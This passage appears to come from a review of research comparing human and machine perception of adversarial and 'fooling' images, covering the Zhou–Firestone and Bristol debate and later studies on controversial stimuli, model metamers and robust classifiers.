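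By all of these measures, people did better than chance on the 2014 pictures. The Bristol group found the same with new participants. When people chose among four labels, three of them random, they picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Whether people saw the objects

Participants were asked "What is this?", but they had to choose from the 48 labels, so nobody could answer "stripes". Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that people probably did not truly recognise most of the pictures, and would have struggled to identify what they showed without some idea of the options.

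Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog. Similarly, they suggest, the evolved pictures look more like pinwheels and bagels than like baseballs or roofs, but don't look as if they *are* pinwheels and bagels. AlexNet couldn't make this distinction because it had to give every picture a label from its list.

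A rough calculation supports the idea that people were mostly choosing the best available label. Suppose a person knows the machine's label for a share *k* of the pictures and guesses the rest. Then

agreement = *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance

Agreement of 74.2% with two labels gives a *k* of 48%, while 10.1% with 48 labels gives a *k* of 8%. The pictures were the same, so *k* can't just be the share of pictures in which people saw the object. Someone who sees a bagel should choose "bagel" from either list. More likely, people noticed something golden and round, which is usually enough to choose between two labels but fits several on a list of 48.

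The length of the list may have caused part of the drop. Firestone noted that people often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read 48 labels, and that he and Zhou had designed the task to be taxing. A fairer comparison would keep the number of labels the same and change only how well the wrong ones fit the image.

Dujmović and colleagues did this in the first of their own experiments. They showed people ten of the 48 pictures, with four labels to choose from for each. For 100 people, the three alternatives were random. For another 100, the researchers chose ImageNet classes that shared some visible feature with the picture, such as "table lamp" for the glowing orange curve that AlexNet labelled a volcano.

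People chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were similar-looking things. Guessing would give 25%. By the formula above, the share of labels that people "knew" fell from 33% to 5%, even though the pictures and the number of labels were the same. AlexNet had given its labels more than 99% confidence when choosing among all the labels on its list.

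Firestone objected that the researchers had chosen rival labels that looked right to them, so it was unsurprising that other people agreed. He also pointed out that 28.5% was still significantly above chance, and that his own experiment with AlexNet's second choices had already shown that better alternatives reduce agreement.

The Bristol group accepted the worry about choosing labels by eye, and said they were not claiming that agreement would be near chance if people could choose from all 1,000 classes. The experiment still showed that, for most of these pictures, people could see several objects about equally well, which fits poorly with the idea that they had recognised one in particular.

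AlexNet's second choice is also a weaker test than it seems. When the first choice gets more than 99% confidence, the second gets less than 1% and may not be the label people would find most tempting. Zhou and Firestone took their result as evidence that people notice "deeper features" than colour and shape. The experiment with similar-looking labels makes that claim hard to defend, at least for the ten pictures tested.

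### The few pictures that people could identify

People's accuracy varied widely from picture to picture. According to the blog post, when people had all 48 labels to choose from, they best matched the pictures of a chain-link fence, a spotlight and a monarch butterfly. All three were among the pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had singled out as resembling their subjects.

Dujmović and colleagues describe agreement on 21 of the 48 pictures as at or below chance. Firestone replied that 39 of the 48 were numerically above chance. Both counts can be right if the 21 include pictures on which people did better than chance, but not by enough to rule out luck.

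The labels that people chose most often are better evidence of recognition than either count. AlexNet's label was the most popular choice for 12 of the 48 pictures when people guessed the machine's answer, and for ten when they answered "What is this?" If people had chosen at random, it would have been the most popular for about one picture. Across all 48 pictures, AlexNet's label ranked ninth or tenth on average, while a random ranking would put it between 24th and 25th.

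Most of the pictures contained some information about the label, but usually not enough to single it out. This fits Zhou and Firestone's own finding that when people guessed the machine's label, it was among the group's five most popular guesses for 63% of the pictures, against 10.4% by chance. That is impressive for a group, but most individuals could still have chosen something else.

*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported similar differences. People chose from the same ten labels for every picture, so guessing would give 10% agreement. Actual agreement ranged from 5% for one CPPN picture to 59% for another. People also rated their confidence, which was far below AlexNet's 99.6%.

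A disagreement over a red panda shows how hard it is to tell recognition from guessing. In one Bristol experiment, few people chose "lesser panda" for the picture AlexNet had given that label. Firestone thought the participants might not have known the animal by that name, and predicted that more would have chosen "red panda" because the picture has a red patch in the middle. The Bristol group answered that choosing "red panda" because of a red patch was the sort of educated guess they had described. Both explanations could be right, and even if more people chose "red panda", that wouldn't show that anyone had seen a panda.

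Asking people to name the pictures without a list would be a better test. The Bristol group came close when, to prepare another experiment, they asked 20 people to suggest three labels for each of 20 pictures. But they used these only to find tempting wrong answers and did not report how often anyone named the class the machine had chosen.

### Good and bad pictures of the same class

As with White's cello print, people and AlexNet may choose the same label because of different features. None of these experiments removed features one at a time to check, so their evidence about shared features is indirect.

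If AlexNet had learned what a tile roof looks like roughly as people do, people should agree with most of its confident "tile roof" labels. Dujmović and colleagues could test this because the 2014 evolution runs had produced five pictures for each class. For ten classes, they asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the object. They then showed the best pictures to one new group of 100 and the worst to another, with random alternatives.

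Agreement was well above the 25% chance level for the best pictures and significantly below it for the worst, although AlexNet was equally confident about both. The researchers' replies to Firestone give the example of the tile roof, where agreement was 75% for one picture and about 17% for another. A score below chance means that people avoided the machine's label in favour of random ones.

Firestone objected that the result was almost guaranteed. He and Zhou had already predicted that evolution would produce some pictures that people can decipher and some that they can't, so picking out the worst ones will yield low agreement. This is a good defence of the claim that people beat chance on a typical picture, but it doesn't explain why AlexNet treated the good and bad tile roofs alike. People either didn't see whatever made AlexNet confident about the bad one or didn't associate it with roofs.

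For an earlier draft, the Bristol researchers chose the best and worst pictures themselves. The reviewers asked for an independent poll, and the result was much the same.

### When ten networks agree

Low agreement between people and AlexNet doesn't prove that they process images in fundamentally different ways. GoogLeNet also usually gave AlexNet's evolved pictures a different top label than AlexNet did, and few people would conclude that those two networks have nothing important in common.

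The reviewers raised this problem, and Dujmović and colleagues responded with a new experiment. From 10,000 evolved pictures, they chose 20 that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. If networks agree on a picture because it contains some robust feature of the object, one might expect people to notice it too.

People again scored well above 25% when the alternatives were random, but slightly below it when the alternatives were tempting. They also agreed with each other more than with the networks, which suggests that they saw something else in the pictures rather than choosing at random.

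The design made low agreement more likely in two ways. First, the lead researcher removed any picture that plainly showed its subject, so the result applies to fooling images and not to everything that evolution produced. Second, the tempting wrong labels came from the 20 people who had suggested names for the pictures. If several of them thought a picture looked like a lamp, offering "lamp" would draw people away from the machine's label. Still, when the alternatives were tempting, making the networks agree on a label did little to increase how often people chose it.

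Zhou and Firestone had proposed what they called the "knowable noise" conjecture. It says that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class if three conditions hold:

- the altering pattern is visible
- the images are robust and work on several networks
- the network under attack recognises ordinary images about as well as people do

The 20 pictures come close to meeting these conditions, and people found the pictures' labels more fitting than random ones. This result fits the conjecture if "resemble" means looking more like the target than like a random object, but fits it much less well if people must be able to tell what the target is.

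### Pictures on which people do no better than guessing

Agreement also depends on how researchers make the pictures. In another Bristol experiment, 198 people sorted four kinds of evolved picture, with ten labels for each, so guessing would give 10% agreement with the machine. People agreed with it about 26% of the time for ImageNet pictures. For pictures evolved to fool a digit classifier, agreement was 13.5% for CPPN designs and 10.4% for static. The 13.5% is significantly above chance, but the researchers attribute much of it to people's tendency to answer "0" and "1".

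The group also made new static by using gradients to change random pixels until a network's confidence exceeded 99%. People saw three of these pictures alongside photographs of an object and had to choose which picture contained the object. They did no better than the 33.3% expected from guessing, whether the pictures were made with AlexNet or ResNet-18. No picture had agreement significantly above chance.

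Firestone accepted this result and called the experiment the paper's most interesting contribution. People could use something in the evolved static of 2014, possibly the small objects near the centre, but they found nothing they could use in the new static. The term "television static" therefore covers both pictures that people can sometimes match and ones they can't match at all.

Firestone suggested that the difference may lie in people's eyes rather than in how they recognise objects. A network receives every pixel value exactly, while a person sees a blurred version on a screen. If the useful information is in tiny variations between pixels, people might fail because they never receive it. As support, he cited an experiment in which perturbations designed to fool networks fitted with a simulated retina also influenced people.

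Dujmović and colleagues doubt that the limits of human eyesight are the main explanation. People could see the bad tile roof as clearly as the good one, and other attacks work by visibly changing an object's colour or pose. Firestone agreed that eyesight can't explain the results for CPPN pictures, but maintained that it might explain those for static. Blurring the static before showing it to the network would help settle this. If the network's confidence fell sharply, the information must have been in details too fine for people to use.

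### Firestone's case for fairer comparisons

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, placed the dispute within a broader distinction, borrowed from the linguist Noam Chomsky, between competence (what a person or system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They may know that things fall and lack only the motor control to show it.

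Firestone argues that tests of people and machines should make similar allowances. A person shown one of the evolved pictures might describe vertical bars on a swirling background. AlexNet can't give that kind of answer, so it labels the picture a crossword puzzle. A person who had to choose between "crossword puzzle", "bagel", "starfish" and "school bus" may well give the same answer. The person would be confident only that this was the best label available, and Firestone thinks AlexNet's confidence means roughly the same.

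This makes the machine's answers seem less bizarre. But a fair comparison must also give people the alternatives that AlexNet had. AlexNet chose "volcano" with "table lamp" on its list, whereas most people in the original experiments never had to choose between labels for such similar-looking things. By Firestone's standard, the experiment with similar-looking labels is fairer in this respect, even though the researchers chose those labels by eye. Firestone mentions the Bristol paper only in passing in his article and doesn't discuss its results.

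Unfair tests can also hide similarities. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that people's explicit answers leave out much of what they perceive, so comparisons based on those answers can underestimate the overlap with machines. People in the 48-label experiments may have noticed more than they reported. That possibility is a reason to be careful about a low score, but it doesn't show that what they left out matches what AlexNet uses.

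Firestone describes a test in which networks had to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same or different. In one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. He accepts this gap as a real difference between people and those networks, because poor eyesight and restricted labels can't explain it.

Later studies of other images also found that people and networks use different features. *Extreme image transformations affect humans and machines differently* reports that in heavily scrambled photographs, people relied on object boundaries and contours, while networks relied more on colour and texture. This fits the Bristol group's view better than the idea that both use the same features, although scrambled photographs are not fooling images.

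Newer networks may recognise objects more as people do. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) found that vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on pictures and text, matched people's patterns of responses better than older convolutional networks did. The Bristol researchers had also become less dismissive of deep networks. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues agreed with most of their commentators that these networks will play an important role in modelling human vision. But a network that responds more like people when recognising objects could still label a picture with high confidence when people see only a coloured curve in it.

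## Later tests with images built to compare people and machines

Nguyen and colleagues evolved their pictures to raise a classifier's confidence, and people guessed the labels only afterwards. Later researchers used two methods to make images specifically for comparing people with machines.

Images can be built to compare people and machines in two ways. The first is to alter an image so that a network's answer changes, then measure whether people's answers shift in the same direction. With a good control, such as the same alteration turned upside down, a difference in people's answers must come from the alteration rather than the choice of labels. The second is to make images for which two networks give different answers, or images that a network can't distinguish from a photograph. People's answers to these can prove that a network processes an image differently from people, whereas a matching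 label doesn't show whether both relied on the same features.

### Altered photographs at a glance

Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues took the first approach in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They asked 38 people to sort photographs into two classes, such as dog and cat or spider and snake. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns. At that speed people make some mistakes even with unaltered photographs, so a small influence might be measurable.

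A program had altered some of the photographs to make ten networks confuse the two classes. It changed colour values by up to 32 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, enough for people to notice. The researchers also put a blurring layer in front of the networks to imitate how the eye sees less detail away from the centre of gaze.

People made more errors on these photographs than on ones with the same alteration flipped upside down. Some people were tested on more than one pair of classes, which gave 91 comparisons. In 61 of them, the person was less accurate with the upright alteration, when about half would be expected if flipping the alteration made no difference. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to present the same data and reports an average increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage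 points.

Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials with no correct answer, to test whether the alteration caused errors just by hiding something useful, such as the edge of an ear. Someone choosing between cat and dog might see an aeroplane that the program had altered towards "dog", this time by 40 steps. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target class significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Damage to the photograph can't easily explain this, because an aeroplane has no dog features to hide.

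The preference was significant among quicker answers but not among the slowest third. Given unlimited time, people could generally still name the original object.

### A slight bias without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 steps. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class, instead of naming an object.

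In the most convincing experiment, with 389 people, the original photograph showed neither of the classes in the question. For example, a program might alter a photograph of an omelette towards "elephant" in one version and towards "clock" in the other. In some blocks of trials the question was which version looked more like an elephant, and in others which looked more like a clock. Someone who preferred the sharper or the noisier version would pick the same one both times, so this preference would cancel out.

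Across all sizes of alteration, people chose the version the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With alterations of only two steps, they chose it 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

Under the formula from the label-guessing experiments, a score of 52% corresponds to knowing the answer for 4% of the pairs and guessing the rest, while the network's score corresponds to knowing the answer for about 71% of them. The human effect is tiny but real, since hundreds of people showed it and the result held for every pair of classes.

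The effect is also a bias in people's choices rather than a change in what they see, so someone who picks one omelette as the more elephant-like still sees an omelette. When the researchers showed single altered images and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

In a direct comparison, people more often preferred alterations made with a transformer to those made with a convolutional network. The transformer's alterations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and the transformer itself relied slightly less on texture. But edges correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16), so they explain at most part of the preference.

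### Alterations that change what people see

The altered images in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) had a much larger effect. A program altered photographs of animals to change the answer of a robust classifier, a type that responds less to faint patterns. Then 119 people saw the altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

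Gaziv's group limited the total size of the alteration instead of the change to each colour value:

size = √(sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values)

With colour values running from 0 to 1, the main limit on the change to a picture was 30. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would shift every colour value by about 20 steps on the 255 scale. But the program could instead shift only a tenth of the values by about 62 steps each, which is enough to draw something.

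At this limit, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. That figure alone is weak evidence of what people saw, because random guesses among nine categories would be wrong 89% of the time. Changing the photographs enough to make them unrecognizable would therefore have much the same result.

The better evidence comes from alterations aimed at a particular animal. People chose the target animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending in real photographs of the target animal, up to the same limit, and making alterations with an ordinary classifier. Neither had a detectable effect. So they had used the robust classifier to find changes that influence people's choices and are hard to find by other means.

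Having only nine options probably helped people choose the target. They chose it 70% of the time when the program started from random noise, more often than when it started from a photograph. But the researchers concede that the pictures for some animals were often unconvincing, so some people must have been choosing the least bad answer, as they did with the pictures from 2014.

It is debatable whether these images fool people. If a program alters a photograph of a dog until most people call it a frog, the picture arguably now depicts a frog, and both people and the classifier are right. It would then be neither adversarial nor a fooling image, like the evolved chain-link fence. The experiment is better understood as evidence that people and robust classifiers agree, though not completely, on which changes turn one animal into another. People typically needed an alteration about twice as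 large as the classifier did.

### Pictures on which two models disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, looked for differences between people and networks, whereas testing whether people agree with a network's labels tends to reveal what the two have in common. If one model classifies a picture as a 3 and another classifies it as a 7, people can't agree with both, so their answers must count against at least one of the models.

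The group modified its digit classifiers to give each digit its own probability, without having to share out 100%. A model could therefore report two digits in a picture or none. To make two models, A and B, disagree about a 3 and a 7, a program started from noise and used gradient ascent to raise the lowest of four numbers:

- A's probability that the picture contains a 3
- A's probability that it does not contain a 7
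- B's probability that it contains a 7
- B's probability that it does not contain a 3

If these were 95%, 90%, 80% and 95%, the picture would score 80%, the lowest of the four. Three strong results therefore can't make up for a weak one. The researchers counted a picture as controversial if it scored at least 75%.

Thirty people then rated 720 of these pictures and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. For each one, they gave every digit from 0 to 9 a probability from 0% to 100%. They could give every digit 0%, which amounts to answering "none of these", an option missing from the earlier forced-choice tests. Another 60 people did the same with small colour pictures and ten classes of object.

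When two ordinary classifiers disagreed, people mostly could not recognise a digit in the pictures, which was evidence against both classifiers as models of human perception. Adding pictures without digits to one classifier's training did not solve the problem. But when an ordinary classifier disagreed with a generative model, the picture almost always showed a recognisable digit that matched the generative model's classification.

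This fits the 2014 forecast that generative models would be harder to fool, at least for digits. The evidence from the colour pictures is less clear. A classifier with a partly generative training goal predicted people's ratings best overall, but it was not significantly better than robust classifiers on the controversial pictures alone. The purely generative models did worse than the ordinary classifiers on ordinary handwritten digits.

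No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did. Golan and colleagues used this average as a benchmark because people disagree with one another, so no model could be expected to predict everyone's ratings perfectly.

### Digits that divide people

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used classifiers to look for images that people would disagree about. They steered an image generator towards handwritten digits that were ambiguous to classifiers, or that two classifiers labelled differently, and asked people which digit from 0 to 9 they saw. After excluding 154 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks, they had answers for 19,943 images.

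For close to 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers were one of the two digits the program had targeted. Random answers would match one of them 20% of the time. The 80% figure includes pictures where nearly everyone saw the same digit, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the pictures divided people.

Before any training on people's answers, the classifiers were poor at predicting which pictures would divide people. For one classifier, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's was only 0.08, but training it on their answers raised this to 0.74. A classifier could therefore learn which pictures people found ambiguous, though learning to read digits had not been enough to teach it this.

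The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each of 18 people and made pictures on which two people's classifiers disagreed. When the two people split between the target digits, they did so in the predicted direction 12 percentage points more often than with untailored pictures. Classifiers that had learned nothing about individuals should have gotten the direction right about half the time. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that some differences between people are consistent enough to predict.

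### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

A classifier can also differ from people by ignoring things that they notice. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues recorded how strongly each unit in one layer of a network responded to a photograph. They then started from noise and adjusted the pixels until that layer responded in almost the same way.

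The result is a model metamer, an image that differs from the photograph but is equivalent to it for the network. Because each layer works only on the output of earlier ones, every later layer responds to both images in the same way. If people were insensitive to the same differences as the network, they should still be able to recognise the object.

Groups of about 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. People easily recognised images matched at early layers, partly because these still looked like the original photographs. For ten networks trained to recognise objects, people's accuracy fell to near chance on images matched at the last layers, many of which looked like noise.

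The network labels the original photograph correctly, and it gives the metamer the same label because it has discarded whatever distinguishes the two. This is a different failure from labelling stripes as a school bus. Feather and colleagues avoided blurring and similar constraints because these would have made the images more natural and hidden some of the difference. When they added a smoothness rule as a check, people recognised more of the images, but still fewer than with a robust network.

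Robust training made the images easier for people to recognise with every network tested, though images from the last layers remained harder to recognise than photographs. Among robust networks, greater resistance to attacks did not significantly predict more recognisable images. Training a network to rely less on texture did not help either. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method to make images that a network treats as equivalent, and people again found those from a robust network easier to classify.

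Other networks usually failed to recognise an ordinary network's late-layer images too. Across many networks and layers, people tended to recognise the same images that other networks did. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from quirks of individual networks rather than something all machines share. Researchers can't easily check whether each person has similar quirks, because making a metamer for someone would require detailed access to their brain.

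The test is better for ruling models out than for confirming them, because a network that passed every pixel through unchanged would produce perfectly recognisable metamers even though it could not recognise anything.

### The gap in 2026

The most recent direct comparison used evolution again, this time to search an image generator's pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, wanted pictures that divided robust classifiers but still contained something object-like. The procedure was:

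1. Take two robust ImageNet classifiers and give each a different target, such as "lion" for one and "garbage truck" for the other.
2. Let an evolutionary algorithm propose 22 settings for the generator. Each setting has 130 numbers, two of which control how the classes are mixed.
3. Draw the 22 pictures and show them to both classifiers.
4. Score each picture by multiplying the first classifier's confidence in "lion" by the second's confidence in "garbage truck".
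5. Move the search towards the settings that scored best, and repeat for up to 500 generations.
6. After at least eight runs, keep the three pictures with the highest score on a stricter measure, the lower of the two confidences.
7. Ask ten people whether each picture shows a lion or a garbage truck, and whether they are certain, hesitating or guessing.

Sixty people between them judged 1,008 pictures, which were made using four classifiers and eight classes. People agreed with the classifier used to make a picture 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, depending on the classifier, where chance is 50%. A person's answer matched the majority view of the other people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when people were certain, they agreed with the classifiers only about half the time.

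The four classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, because every human answer matched one classifier and contradicted another. It is more informative that no classifier stood out. In the researchers' simulations, a classifier that shared people's preferences scored about 85% to 88% on its own pictures, which would have pulled the average for the other three well below 50%.

Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures, give a fairer measure of the gap. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap of 14 percentage points was measured on pictures chosen because robust classifiers disagree about them. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the classifiers best at resisting attacks matched people more closely.

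People chose between only two labels, so high agreement doesn't prove that they clearly saw a lion. Some of the pictures were ambiguous or hard to describe. But the classifiers were limited to the same two labels, so the limited choice can't explain why people agreed with each other more than the classifiers agreed with people.

These results don't cover models that answer questions about pictures in words. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared 20 of these vision-language models with the consensus among people, using images not optimised to cause disagreement. When people could look for as long as they liked, the models' agreement with the consensus was modest, and disagreement among the people did not explain why.

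Researchers have also tested whether people notice when images have been altered to mislead vision-language models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looked through 50 images, half of them altered, and marked the ones they thought had been changed. They caught 42% of the altered images when each colour value could change by up to 16 steps, and 27.4% when the limit was 8. The test did not measure whether the alterations influenced what people saw. The omelette experiment suggests that an alteration can influence people without their noticing it, since people there leaned slightly towards the networks' answer even when the alteration was only two steps.
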